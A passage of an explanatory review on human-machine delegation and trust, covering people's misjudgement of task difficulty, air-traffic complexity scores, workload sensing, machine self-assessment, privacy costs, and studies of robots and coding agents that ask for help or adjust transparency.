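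The experiment also gives some evidence that people act on mistaken views of their own ability. When the AI was good at both crops, people were more confident in their own predictions for the hard crop if its random variation was large but rare than if it was small but constant (2.42 against 2.08 on a five-point scale), even though their predictions were worse (an average error of 13.8 units against 12.0). Erlei and colleagues suggest that the many cases without random variation made people think they had found a rule. People who faced the large, rare variation also delegated the hard crop less often (71 per cent against 78), but this difference was significant only after adjusting for their attitude to risk and their skill with numbers.

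Knowing something about a task seemed to help people judge whether they were better at it than the machine. When the AI was bad at predicting the easy crop, people who were better than the AI delegated to it only 10 to 20 per cent of the time, while those who were worse delegated about 55 per cent of the time. When the AI was bad at predicting the hard crop, everyone delegated less, including people who were even worse than the AI.

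### Do people and machines find the same things hard?

Because large language models answer questions on almost any subject, people have many chances to misjudge what they can do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) draws on 18,972 examples of such guesses. People estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how one had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they didn't change it. In a statistical model of their responses, people were more likely to change their estimate after a wrong answer than after a right one. For example, a right answer to a basic question about colour was unlikely to change their estimate for a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to lower it.

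These expectations can make a better machine less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second is at least as good on every question. A user gives the first model only arithmetic, and it is always right. After seeing the second solve some advanced problems, she concludes that it can do all mathematics and gives it equal numbers of the three kinds of problem, so it gets only two-thirds of them right.

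To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to imitate people's guesses, then compared its predictions with the answers of eight language models. Each of the eight received a score from 0 to 1, which is higher when people's predicted guesses match the model's successes and failures. For a user who relies on a model whenever she thinks it has at least a 50 per cent chance of being right, GPT-4 scored highest (0.569). For a user who demands 99 per cent, which suits tasks where mistakes have serious consequences, it scored lowest (0.379), though the models hardly differed at that level, where the best score was only 0.392. The researchers measured people's guesses but not their decisions to use a model, which they calculated from the guesses.

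Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, found that the questions people found easy were also easy for the models they studied. But making models larger and training them to follow instructions did not produce a range of easy questions that users could trust them to answer correctly. Users who assumed that a model would never fail at something simple would therefore sometimes have trusted it too much.

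More recent studies suggest that strong models have become more consistent on some simple tasks. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), GPT-5 followed word-count instructions 96 per cent of the time and scored 88 per cent on a stricter test of whether it still complied when an instruction changed slightly. Qwen3-32B, a weaker model, scored 83 and 40 per cent. Someone who saw either model follow one instruction would probably expect it to follow a nearly identical one, and would be right much more often with GPT-5. GPT-5 is no longer among the newest models, so the gap between the two scores may have narrowed further.

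But difficulty still differs between people and models. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports results from word puzzles with spelling rules. In the puzzles that contained the word "loll", 83 per cent of people found it, while the models missed it 98 per cent of the time. Puzzle difficulty matched more closely between models than between any model and people, although the two comparisons used different units. The paper concludes that some causes of difficulty affect both people and models, while others affect only models.

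*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), an analysis of many studies in which language models marked short answers, found no reliable link between how closely human markers agreed on a question and how well models marked it. The estimate was very uncertain, so a weak link is possible. Markers tend to disagree when a question is ambiguous or the marking guide is vague, whereas models often struggle with children's spelling, which teachers read easily. A school would therefore have little reason to expect models to do well on the questions its teachers find easiest to mark.

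A small change can also make a problem harder for a machine that could otherwise solve it. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), language models took a graduate economics exam with and without a red herring in the questions. The red herring cut their accuracy by about 21 percentage points on problems that they solved at least half the time without it. The models' own difficulty ratings would have given little warning, because they barely tracked the models' success except on the very hardest problems.

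These newer results show where models fail but don't measure where people expect them to fail. Strong models now make fewer simple mistakes, which should reduce overreliance on models for simple tasks. But people who rarely see a model make a mistake may come to trust it with tasks it can't do. Testing this possibility would require repeating Vafa and colleagues' survey with current models and users who know them well.

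### From a wrong belief to a wrong decision

A mistaken belief about a machine affects reliance only if people act on it. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people who believed more strongly that an AI would be right were substantially more likely to delegate to it, on tasks involving grammar, travel and questions about images. The link was weakest for images, where people already delegated a lot. Correcting a wrong belief about a machine would therefore plausibly change what people delegate to it, at least when they don't already delegate nearly everything.

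Wrong beliefs can also cancel out. Suppose the supervisor underestimates how tangled a wood is and overrates both the drone and herself. She gives the drone an 85 per cent chance of success and herself 80, when the real figures are 66 and 60, so she still makes the right choice between them. But if she could have called the drone back, she may have let it search a wood that nobody should have searched by air. Misjudging a task may therefore harm the decision to attempt it more than the choice of who does it.

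The table separates what the experiments measured from what has to be inferred.

| What people misjudge | Evidence of the misjudgement | Evidence that it changes reliance |
|---|---|---|
| How a device or policy works | Measured | Inferred |
| Their own ability on hard questions | Measured, but perhaps small | Inferred |
| Their own ability with the hard crop | Measured | Measured, but weak |
| An AI's ability with the easy crop, after it fails on the hard one | Measured in one of two settings | Measured in both |
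| A language model's ability, after seeing one answer | Measured | Calculated from people's guesses |
| An aid's ability on hard searches, after it fails on easy ones | Inferred from behaviour | Measured |

People steered hospital robots through complex deliveries even though the robots succeeded at these as often as at simple ones. They may have made a similar mistake about the machine, but the researchers did not ask them how often they expected each delivery to succeed. An experiment could ask people to estimate the number of parts in a task, their own chance of success and the machine's, just before they choose who should do it. This could show which estimate misled them.

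## How can a machine estimate the complexity that people face?

People misjudge how hard a task is, both for themselves and for a machine, so they might make better decisions if the machine gave them an estimate. In *A Review of Theoretical and Practical Challenges of Trusted Autonomy*, Abbass, Leu and Merrick propose software for this, called the complexity management module. It is one of seven parts of a design called the Trust Bus. In computing, a bus is a shared channel through which a machine's parts exchange data. The Trust Bus would carry messages between a machine's modules, and it would also learn from those messages and modify them on the way.

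| Part of the Trust Bus | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Actors and entities memory | Store what the machine knows about the people, machines and objects around it |
| Identity management | Establish who each actor is, and keep checking |
| Intent management | Estimate what each actor intends |
| Emotion management | Model the emotional state of each actor |
| Risk management | Keep a register of risks and analyse uncertainties |
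| Complexity management | Estimate the complexity that the trustor and other actors face, and how well they can manage it |
| Trust production | Use the other parts to decide whom to trust |

The trustor in this design is usually the machine, because the paper is about how a machine could come to trust a person. But the module would also cover the other actors, so a drone with the module would estimate how much the supervisor in the valley has to deal with.

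Abbass, Leu and Merrick describe the module in four sentences, two of which explain that they want it because complexity drives decisions to trust. They give no formula, list of input data or test of whether an estimate is right. To build the module, an engineer would need to estimate how demanding the situation is, how much of the person's capacity is in use, and how likely the machine is to succeed. Researchers have methods for each, but they developed them largely for other purposes.

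### How demanding is the situation?

A computer can estimate the complexity of air traffic as it moves because radar already tracks the aircraft. Each controller or small team keeps aircraft apart in one block of airspace, called a sector. In the 1990s, the American system warned staff when it expected the number of aircraft in a sector to pass a threshold. Sridhar, Sheth and Grabbe (1998) objected in *Airspace Complexity and its Application in Air Traffic Management* that these thresholds did not adequately represent how difficult the traffic was.

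Laudeman, Shelden and colleagues (1998), in *Dynamic Density*, developed a score that takes account of what the aircraft are doing. They interviewed five current and former controllers about what makes traffic complex, and kept eight factors that a computer could work out from radar data in real time. After testing, they dropped two of the eight, which left

*D* = 0.79*N* + 2.17*H* + 0.88*A* + 1.02*S*<sub>5</sub> + 1.18*S*<sub>10</sub> + 1.85*C*<sub>40</sub> + 1.85*C*<sub>70</sub>.

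*N* is the number of aircraft in the sector. *H* is how many turned by more than 15 degrees in the past two minutes, and *A* is how many changed height by more than 750 feet. *S*<sub>5</sub> counts aircraft whose nearest neighbour is within 5 nautical miles, and *S*<sub>10</sub> those whose nearest neighbour is 5 to 10 miles away. *C*<sub>40</sub> counts aircraft on course to come too close to another that is now 25 to 40 miles away, and *C*<sub>70</sub> does the same for 40 to 70 miles. In Wood's terms, *N* roughly measures component complexity, the predicted conflicts measure coordinative complexity, and the turns and changes of height measure dynamic complexity.

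The table applies the formula to two invented sectors with ten aircraft each.

| | Weight | Steady sector | Unsettled sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 0.79 | 10 | 10 |
| Turned | 2.17 | 0 | 4 |
| Changed height | 0.88 | 1 | 3 |
| Nearest neighbour 5 to 10 miles away | 1.18 | 0 | 2 |
| Conflict predicted, 25 to 40 miles apart | 1.85 | 0 | 2 |
| Score | | 8.8 | 25.3 |

The sectors would be equal by a simple count of aircraft, but by this formula the unsettled one is as demanding as a sector with 32 aircraft that all fly straight and level.

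To test the score, observers sat behind controllers in Denver for 24.5 hours and recorded actions such as radio calls and adjustments to the radar display. The number of aircraft alone accounted for 33 per cent of the variation in how active the controllers were. Adding the eight factors, all with a weight of 1, raised this to 55 per cent. Laudeman and colleagues then used half of the data to fit the weights and the other half to test them. In the test half, the fitted weights accounted for 50 per cent of the variation, compared with about 45 per cent for equal weights. Adding the factors therefore improved the score more than fitting their weights did.

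With equal weights, the score's correlation with activity varied widely, from .35 in one observation period to .95 in another. All the data came from four high-altitude sectors, and Laudeman and colleagues leave open whether the weights would suit other airspace.

Controllers' activity is also an imperfect measure of their workload. When a controller tells a pilot to turn, her radio call adds to her activity and the turn raises *H*, so both rise whether the decision was hard or easy. Laudeman and colleagues attribute the heavy weight on turns to controllers directing arriving aircraft towards an airport. If a controller became so overloaded that she stopped giving instructions, the score might fall when she most needed help.

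Controllers weighted the factors differently from the fitted formula. In a survey in Oakland, 65 controllers gave the highest weight, 4.00, to a predicted conflict with an aircraft less than 25 miles away. The fitted weight was 0.10, which was not significantly different from zero, so Laudeman and colleagues dropped this factor and one other. They suggest that such conflicts were too rare to have much effect on the data. For two aircraft 20 miles apart and heading for a conflict, the factor adds 8 points under the controllers' weights and none under the formula. A score fitted to ordinary traffic can therefore leave out the rare events that put controllers under the most pressure.

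The methods agree better on heading changes. The Oakland controllers gave a heading change 2.4 times the weight of an aircraft's presence, and in the fitted weights the ratio is 2.7. *An Empirically grounded Agent Based simulator for the Air Traffic Management* (2016) cites a separate set of weights from three controllers, who thought heading changes were about twice as complex as traffic density.

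A complexity score is more useful if it gives people time to prepare. Sridhar and colleagues tried to forecast scores 20 minutes ahead for ten sectors around Dallas and Fort Worth. At first, their software used data only on aircraft inside the region or within about 50 miles of it, and the forecasts were on average 9.9 points too low. Adding data from up to 250 miles away reduced the gap to 7.2 points, which is still as much as seven to nine aircraft in steady flight would add to the score, depending on the weights. Forecasts were worst for some of the sectors that handled departures, because the software made no prediction for an aircraft until radar detected it.

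Newer programs learn from the pattern of traffic instead of adding up a fixed list of counts. *Air Traffic Controller Workload Level Prediction using Conformalized Dynamical Graph Learning* (2023) and *Air Traffic Controller Task Demand via Graph Neural Networks* (2025) both treat the traffic as a graph, a set of points with links between them. Such a program could learn that some aircraft are harder to manage together than separately. Its estimates still depend on what the data record, which may not include other disruptions to a controller's work, such as the faulty radio equipment mentioned in the 2023 paper.

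### How busy is the person?

The same traffic score can represent different amounts of work for different controllers. The Oakland controllers disagreed widely about the weights, with standard deviations of about 1 on a five-point scale. To find out how much of one person's capacity is in use, a machine needs data about that person.

The simplest method is to ask people. In NASA's Task Load Index, a widely used questionnaire, they rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. The answers are easy to interpret, but filling in a form during a storm leaves a drone supervisor even less time for her drones. If she fills it in afterwards, she has to rely on memory, and the machine gets the information too late to use it.

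Researchers can also give people a small extra task and see how well they do it. If the main job takes up most of their capacity, they should do worse on the extra task. Mangalindan and Srivastava used students' tracking of a moving ball in a similar way. Researchers can't tell from the result whether someone has no attention to spare or has decided that the extra task doesn't matter. The extra task also adds work, though a real job may already include a suitable one. For example, a drone could roughly estimate its supervisor's load from how long she takes to answer routine radio calls.

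A machine can measure people's eyes without interrupting them. A camera can follow a person's gaze, or electrodes beside the eyes can pick up the voltage changes that eye movements produce. Pupils tend to widen with mental effort, but they also widen in dim light, so a cloud passing over the valley could be mistaken for a rise in workload. Gaze shows which drone's display the supervisor is looking at, but not whether she has taken in the information.

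A machine could also use EEG, the recording of electrical activity from the scalp. IEEE Brain's *Towards the Design of BCI-based Accelerated Training System for Air Traffic Controllers* explains that changes in the rhythm of these signals reflect the demands of a task. EEG is fast, and some of the equipment that Abbass, Leu and Merrick list takes 20,000 readings a second per channel. Systems can have up to 256 channels, which at that rate would produce about 5 million readings a second. *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* treats EEG as a good way to decide when to switch on automation because it can track workload without disturbing the task.

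Taking many readings does not guarantee a good estimate. Suppose the supervisor wears a headset that is right 79 per cent of the time, which is how often the EEG classification by Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues matched whether a photograph was easy or hard. Assume that it is equally accurate whether or not she is overloaded, and that she is overloaded 10 per cent of the time. The headset correctly signals overload in 0.79 × 0.10 = 7.9 per cent of readings and wrongly signals it in 0.21 × 0.90 = 18.9 per cent, so about seven in ten of its warnings are false. Averaging many readings would help if the errors were independent, but they often won't be, because a loose electrode or a tense jaw can distort the signal for minutes at a time.

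Accuracy on one person in one session can also be misleading. A program learns to recognise high workload from recorded signals, which vary between people. They also vary from day to day in the same person, for example because the electrodes sit in slightly different places or the person slept badly. A fair test would train the program on some people and try it on others, then repeat the trial on a later day. A program that needs new recordings from every user before every shift might still suit an air traffic control centre, but it is unlikely to suit a flood rescue.

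A machine that senses a person also has to sense her surroundings. Abbass, Leu and Merrick point out that her temperature may change because someone adjusted the air conditioning, and her voice may change because she is tired or has been talking for a long time. If the machine records only the person, it can't distinguish these causes from a change in workload.

Abbass and his colleagues tried to combine data on air traffic controllers with data on their environment. The slides in Abbass's *On TRUST in Humans and Machines* set out the steps. The machine receives one stream of data from the person and another from the environment. It cleans up the signals in each stream, picks out useful features, and uses them to estimate the person's mental state and the state of the environment. It then uses both states to choose an action. The slides link this scheme to *The Computational Air Traffic Control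 Brain*, a 2014 paper by Abbass and others that aims to integrate controllers' brain activity with the traffic in real time. According to UNSW's *Combining man and machine*, the researchers combined data from the controllers with data on aircraft movements, distance, altitude, speed and weather.

This pairing could show whether a controller's signals rise and fall with the traffic she is handling. The slides give no figures for how closely the two matched, so they support the design without showing how well it works. In *Visual and auditory reaction time for air traffic controllers*, Abbass, Tang and colleagues (2014) recorded controllers' EEG while they took a test of how quickly and correctly they responded to sights and sounds. The test can link brain signals to the speed and accuracy of responses, but it includes no traffic, so it can't show that the signals track airspace complexity.

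### How likely is the machine to succeed?

When a machine assesses itself by estimating its own chance of success, what it tells people about the result is one kind of assurance. Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, define an assurance as any property or behaviour of an artificially intelligent agent that can raise or lower a user's trust. Their survey concentrates on assurances about the machine's competence, its predictability and "situational normality". This suggests that a drone assessing itself has to work out how well it performs in familiar conditions and whether today's conditions are familiar.

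The easiest way to estimate competence is from past results. Abbass, Leu and Merrick review a method that one agent can use to judge another, and a drone could apply the same method to itself. If it starts with no opinion about its chances and then succeeds *m* times and fails *n* times, its expected chance of success is

(*m* + 1) / (*m* + *n* + 2).

Suppose the drone has completed 48 of 50 flights. The formula gives 49/52, or 94 per cent. But 46 of the 50 flights were over open fields, and the drone completed only three of the four in woods. If it counts only the flights in woods, the formula gives 4/6, or 67 per cent, and with so little data the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 95 per cent. Most of the drone's record is irrelevant to the wooded slope, and the relevant part is too short to give a precise estimate, so the drone should report its confidence in the estimate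 as well as the estimate itself. Abbass, Leu and Merrick bring together models that produce both figures, and note that a trustor may choose to ignore an estimate with low confidence.

A machine can use simulation to assess how well it would do a task it has never done. Before the drone enters the wood, it could simulate the flight 1,000 times with different gusts and battery levels, and count how often it gets through. Unlike an average over past flights, the result applies to this route, but it is only as accurate as the simulation of the wood.

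A machine may also need several self-assessments. Israelsen and Ahmed recommend stating which of a machine's abilities an assurance concerns, since a machine may plan well but perceive badly. If a drone is good at choosing a path between branches but poor at seeing them in low light, it could give a figure for each ability instead of only an overall chance of success. Its supervisor would then know that waiting for the sun to come out might help.

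Whatever method a machine uses, its figures should match its results. Caskade, the aid that advised students on steering a ship, correctly gave higher confidence figures for easier problems, but the increase in confidence was much smaller than the increase in its reliability.

Large language models are harder to assess because people ask them about almost anything. A model can output a probability that its answer is right, or a separate program can learn from the model's past answers which questions the model tends to get wrong. Either method can look better than it is. Suppose a model answers 100 questions on history and 100 on physics, and gets 90 and 50 of them right. A program that uses only the subject predicts a 90 per cent chance of success for every history question and 50 per cent for every physics question. These predictions match the model's overall results in each subject, but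 they can't show which questions within a subject the model is more likely to get wrong.

A common test of such a program pairs a question that the model got right with one that it got wrong, and checks whether the program gave the first a higher chance of being right. Ties count as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The program in the example scores 0.74, although within either subject it does no better than guessing. It also has no basis for predicting whether the model will get a question on law right. A user with an unusual question needs the program's score on subjects that it has not seen before.

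Even in a familiar subject, a language model's judgement of difficulty can be a poor predictor of its success, as it was for most of the economics problems in *Wrong and More Confident*.

### Why one number would not be enough

The estimates measure different things, and the supervisor needs different ones for different decisions. Combining them into one complexity figure, shown on a screen in green, amber or red, would be convenient but would hide those differences.

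The table shows three situations in which she has to decide whether to leave a drone alone. Each estimate runs from 0 to 1, and higher is worse. The last two columns use Cofta's model from earlier. Here, her risk is the cube of her load, the drone removes 0.25 of her work, and dealing with the drone adds 0.1.

| Demands of the route | Her load | Drone's chance of failing | Average of the three | Her risk alone | Her risk with the drone |
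|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

The average is the same in all three situations, so the screen would show amber each time. But she should rely on the drone in the first and third and fly it herself in the second. The average also doesn't show the urgency of the first situation, where her risk is high whatever she does. Changing the weights would separate these three cases but make others look alike, because in any weighted sum a low value on one estimate can cancel out a high value on another.

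Unlike the drone's chance of failing, workload is also hard to fit on a scale where lower is always better, because having too little to do can harm performance. A fall in the supervisor's load from 0.9 to 0.5 is an improvement, but a fall from 0.3 to nearly zero may mean that she has stopped paying attention.

Cofta's formula includes the supervisor's load and the drone's chances of success, but not the demands of the route. Those demands are still worth estimating because they affect both, and a machine can often calculate them in advance. For example, a forecast of rain over the wooded slope gives a warning before the supervisor is overloaded or the drone fails, although it doesn't show how much the rain will affect either of them.

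### When the machine misses what makes a situation hard

In bad weather, nearly every pilot who entered a sector in Laudeman and colleagues' study asked the controller for a ride report, information about turbulence ahead. These calls added to the controller's work without changing how any aircraft flew, so they had no effect on the score. A computer that relied on the score would have rated a stormy sector the same as a calm one with the same traffic.

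Radar can also show what an aircraft did but not why. Laudeman and colleagues originally included a term for the controller's intentions, since the same change of height could reflect a routine instruction or the solution to a difficult problem. They left it out of their calculations because it would have been virtually impossible to measure during real operations. The formula also omits rare events, such as a pilot reading back an instruction incorrectly, which Sridhar and colleagues say can place a heavy mental load on a controller.

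Self-assessment can fail in the same way. Suppose the simulated wood contains trees and gusts but no power lines, and the drone gets through it 950 times out of 1,000. It reports a 95 per cent chance of success, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. If a real route has a power line that the drone would hit half the time, its true chance of success there is about 48 per cent. Running 100,000 simulations would cut the margin of error to about 0.14 points but would not correct for the missing power line. The supervisor might then trust the figure more because it looks more precise.

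A machine can try to detect that a situation is unfamiliar, for instance by comparing its camera images with those it learned from. This could work for fog, which changes the whole image, but it won't work for a wire too thin to show up. Israelsen and Ahmed observe that designers expect many systems to perform on data unlike any the systems have seen, although it is rarely obvious whether the new data fit the design's assumptions.

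Keeping the estimates separate helps people catch errors, because averaging them into one figure can hide disagreements between them. For example, if the traffic score is low but the controller is talking constantly and her EEG suggests a high workload, either the sensors are wrong or the score leaves something out, such as a storm. A supervisor in the control room could find out which by asking her.

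The estimates can also agree but all be wrong. If the drone has no data on the power line and the supervisor doesn't know about it, the route looks simple, she shows no sign of strain and the drone reports a high chance of success. Agreement between the estimates is reassuring only if they depend on different information.

### The privacy cost of sensing people

Unlike a traffic score, eye tracking and EEG require data about the controller's body. Abbass, Leu and Merrick note that wearable devices can reveal physical and mental states that the wearers may not be aware of. Doctors use EEG to diagnose epilepsy and to help diagnose sleep disorders, so a recording that an employer collects to measure workload might contain signs of an illness that the employee has not disclosed or does not know about.

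Data that look harmless can also serve other purposes. Abbass, Leu and Merrick give the example of a car that shares its temperature readings to help map conditions across a road network. Someone without access to the car's location might be able to track it by its heat signature. In the valley, an employer could use a record of the supervisor's workload to limit the number of drones she has to watch, or to find whoever seems least busy and assign that person a fifth drone.

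That possibility could make the estimates less accurate as well as harm the people concerned. If the supervisor expects a low reading to bring her more work, she has a reason to answer the radio slowly or exaggerate on the questionnaire. Abbass, Leu and Merrick also place privacy second in their sequence of the factors that build trust, ahead of complexity, so a machine that senses people to manage complexity may lose some of their trust. A headset could reduce the loss of privacy by working out the workload estimate itself, passing on only that figure and deleting the recording, though the employer would still learn how hard each person was finding the job.

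## What can a machine do with its estimate, and does it help?

An estimate of complexity is useful only if the machine or its supervisor acts on it. Suppose the drone in the valley calculates a 60 per cent chance of getting through the woods while its supervisor is busy on the radio. It could ask her for help, change how much information it shows her, take over some of her other work (or hand work back), or show her the figure and let her decide. Experiments on these responses have mostly found better decisions or fewer failures, but trust did not always rise too, and some experiments were very small.

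### Asking for help

Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, designed a robot that decides when to ask for help by estimating how much its supervisor trusts it. The task was the same as in the grocery experiment with the moving ball, but the supervisor had no ball to track. The team again gained 3 points when the robot succeeded alone, lost 4 when it failed and got nothing when the supervisor interrupted. The team gained 1 point when the robot asked for help.

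In the first experiment, 39 students each supervised the robot for 71 items. The researchers left out six students, for reasons such as checking their phones constantly. Obstacles blocked the path to 30 of the items, which counted as high complexity. The robot succeeded on 75 per cent of its attempts at blocked items and 97 per cent of its attempts at clear ones. It asked for help at random, with about a third of the blocked items and a tenth of the clear ones.

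The researchers treated trust as a hidden state, either high or low, as in the hospital study. They estimated how each event changed it.

| Event | Low trust becomes high | High trust becomes low |
|---|---|---|
| Clear item: robot succeeds | 0% | 0% |
| Clear item: robot fails | 0% | 71% |
| Clear item: robot asks for help | 0% | 0% |
| Blocked item: robot succeeds | 64% | 0% |
| Blocked item: robot fails or supervisor interrupts | 12% | 33% |
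| Blocked item: robot asks for help | 13% | 0% |

Success could therefore repair trust if the item was hard, but it did almost nothing if the item was easy. This fits Soh and colleagues' finding that people learn little about hard tasks from watching a machine do easy ones. The evidence that asking for help raises trust is much weaker. The estimate of 13 per cent has a standard error of 17 percentage points and is almost the same as the figure for a failure. Asking did have the advantage of not damaging trust that was already high.

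Supervisors almost always left clear items to the robot, whether their trust was high or low. When the item was blocked, they let the robot try 94 per cent of the time if their trust was high and 43 per cent if it was low. The robot can use these figures to decide whether to ask. If *b* is its estimate of the probability that trust is high, the chance that the supervisor will let it try is 0.94*b* + 0.43(1 − *b*). As before, an attempt she allows is worth 1.25 points on average, while asking is always worth 1.

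The table follows one robot through six blocked items. It starts with the study's estimate that 82 per cent of supervisors have high trust at first.

| Blocked item | Estimate *b* | Chance she lets it try | Value of trying | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.82 | 85% | 1.06 | Tries, and fails |
| Second | 0.57 | 72% | 0.90 | Asks |
| Third | 0.63 | 75% | 0.94 | Asks |
| Fourth | 0.68 | 77% | 0.97 | Asks |
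| Fifth | 0.72 | 80% | 0.99 | Asks |
| Sixth | 0.75 | 81% | 1.02 | Tries |

After the failure, high trust has a 67 per cent chance of staying high and low trust has a 12 per cent chance of becoming high, so the estimated probability of high trust becomes 0.67 × 0.82 + 0.12 × 0.18 = 0.57. Each request for help then closes 13 per cent of the gap between the estimate and 1. Clear items that the robot collects between requests don't change the estimate. One failure therefore leads to four requests.

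This example compares only the points for the current item, but Mangalindan and colleagues calculated the best policy over a long series of items, accounting for how each choice affects later trust. Under that policy, the robot never asks for help with a clear item, and it asks with a blocked one unless *b* is above about 0.73, the same threshold the simpler calculation gives. Near that threshold, trying and asking lead to almost the same expected trust (0.75 and 0.77), so planning ahead changes little. The policy seems to gain points mainly by avoiding interruptions, not by building trust for later.

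The researchers compared this robot with one that ignored trust. Supervisors in the first experiment had interrupted 18 per cent of attempts at blocked items, so an attempt was worth 0.82 × 1.25 = 1.02 points on average. Asking for help was worth slightly less, at 1 point, so the robot that ignored trust never asked. If supervisors had interrupted more than 20 per cent of attempts, it would have asked every time.

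In the second experiment, 20 new participants worked with both robots, and the researchers kept data from 18 of them. Each robot handled 20 clear items and 20 blocked ones. The median score was 84 with the robot that estimated trust and 69 with the other (*p* = .0007). Participants also reported more trust in the trust-estimating robot afterwards (50.7 against 44.9 on a questionnaire, *p* = .03).

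The gain of 15 points is larger than expected from the researchers' estimates. Those estimates give the robot that never asked an average score of about 76, and a robot with these success rates should average only about 81 even if nobody interrupted. The robot that estimated trust may have been lucky, or supervisors may have interrupted at better moments than assumed in the model. Estimating trust probably helped, but perhaps by less than 15 points.

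The robot was equally likely to fail on every blocked item, so its requests depended on the supervisor's trust rather than on its chance of failing. Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, tested requests that also depended on how likely the machine was to be wrong. Participants worked with two image classifiers, both right 80 per cent of the time. One used the probability it had assigned to its label as its confidence. The other got its confidence from a second neural network, trained to predict whether the label was right. Participants had five seconds to decide whether to take over, and the team lost points if they took over from a correct classifier or left an incorrect label in place.

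Participants in the first round reported about 34 per cent more trust in the classifier with the trained self-assessment. Over the whole study, the team performed about 5 per cent better with it. Because the classifiers were equally accurate, the difference must come from the quality of their self-assessments. However, each round had only eight participants, all recruited at the laboratory that ran the study. Participants also saw the classifier's confidence after every image, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the extra trust came from the requests.

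### Coding agents that stop to ask

AI agents that write software already ask for help in everyday use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. People also interrupted it more on complex tasks, but the agent's own stops increased faster. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification in 16.4 per cent of turns and people interrupted in 7.1 per cent, according to Cosmic, a software vendor that wrote about the study.

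The agent sometimes stops for reasons other than doubt about whether it can do the task. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops), and 12 per cent of stops were to request things like passwords or access. Only 13 per cent were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features of the product may affect how often it stops.

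Anthropic develops the agent and used its own model, Claude, to classify task complexity and the reasons for stopping. The study is good evidence that a widely used machine asks more questions as tasks get more complex. It doesn't show whether asking improves the results, because it didn't compare the agent's results with and without questions.

Questions from the agent may matter more on complex tasks because people oversee fewer of the steps. In separate data from other companies' use of Claude, people had some involvement in 87 per cent of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, since Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many. It also found that experienced users of Claude Code let the agent act without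 approval in over 40 per cent of sessions, compared with about 20 per cent for new users. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. They may have switched from approving each action to watching for problems.

### Showing more or less information

A machine that doesn't need help can still change its transparency, which is how much it shows about its reasons. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, designed a controller that varies transparency according to its estimates of a person's trust and workload. Participants in an online game searched 15 buildings per mission, half of which held gunmen on average. A search took 7 seconds in heavy armour and 3 in light armour, but meeting gunmen in light armour took another 20 seconds. A robot surveyed each building first and recommended light or heavy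 armour, and it was right 70 per cent of the time.

At low transparency, participants saw only the robot's report and recommendation. Medium transparency added a bar showing how much danger the robot had detected, and high transparency also added seven thermal images from inside the building. The extra information was valuable because the recommendation alone was a poor guide. Following a recommendation of light armour takes 9 seconds on average (0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23), compared with 7 in heavy armour, so a participant who sees only the recommendation should wear heavy armour whatever the robot recommends.

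The researchers first fitted a model to data from 196 people who used each level of transparency for a whole mission. The model estimates trust from whether a person follows the recommendation, and workload from how long she takes to decide. Before each new building, the controller updates both estimates and chooses the display with the best expected result. The designer sets how much weight it gives to good decisions versus quick ones. With equal weights, it never shows the images, because they take too long to study. With more weight on good decisions, it shows the images when the person's trust is very likely to be high, to keep her from following a wrong recommendation.

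Akash and colleagues tested three versions of the controller in two further studies, keeping data from 100 people in one and 97 in the other. People made the best decisions when the images were always shown, but decided faster without them. All three versions of the controller fell between fixed low and fixed high transparency on both decision quality and speed. With one version, people made better decisions than with fixed medium transparency but took longer. Varying the display therefore let designers choose a balance between speed and accuracy, but it didn't achieve the best result on both. The researchers had also fitted their model to people whose display stayed the same throughout a mission, so the model didn't include how people react when the display keeps changing.

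*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) compared two fixed levels of transparency. In each of 120 missions, 193 participants chose between two uncrewed vehicles based on speed, fuel use and how easily others could detect them. An automated aid recommended one vehicle, and was 65 per cent reliable for half the participants and 90 per cent for the others. Everyone saw the aid's final scores for each vehicle, and those with high transparency also saw how it had adjusted the scores for hazards such as storms.

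Participants had to choose a vehicle and judge whether the aid's information was accurate. A hit meant both accepting a correct recommendation and judging the information correctly.

| Measure | Medium transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 88% | 94% |
| Time for a correct decision | 18.0 seconds | 13.5 seconds |
| Workload, out of 100 | 57.6 | 53.0 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected, 90% reliable aid | 67% | 65% |

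With medium transparency, participants had fewer hits when the aid was less reliable. With high transparency, its reliability made no significant difference to hits. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency can keep people from rejecting an aid's good advice just because the aid is often wrong. But a participant who accepted the right vehicle and misjudged the information did not score a hit, so the improvement may partly reflect better understanding of the aid rather than better reliance on it.

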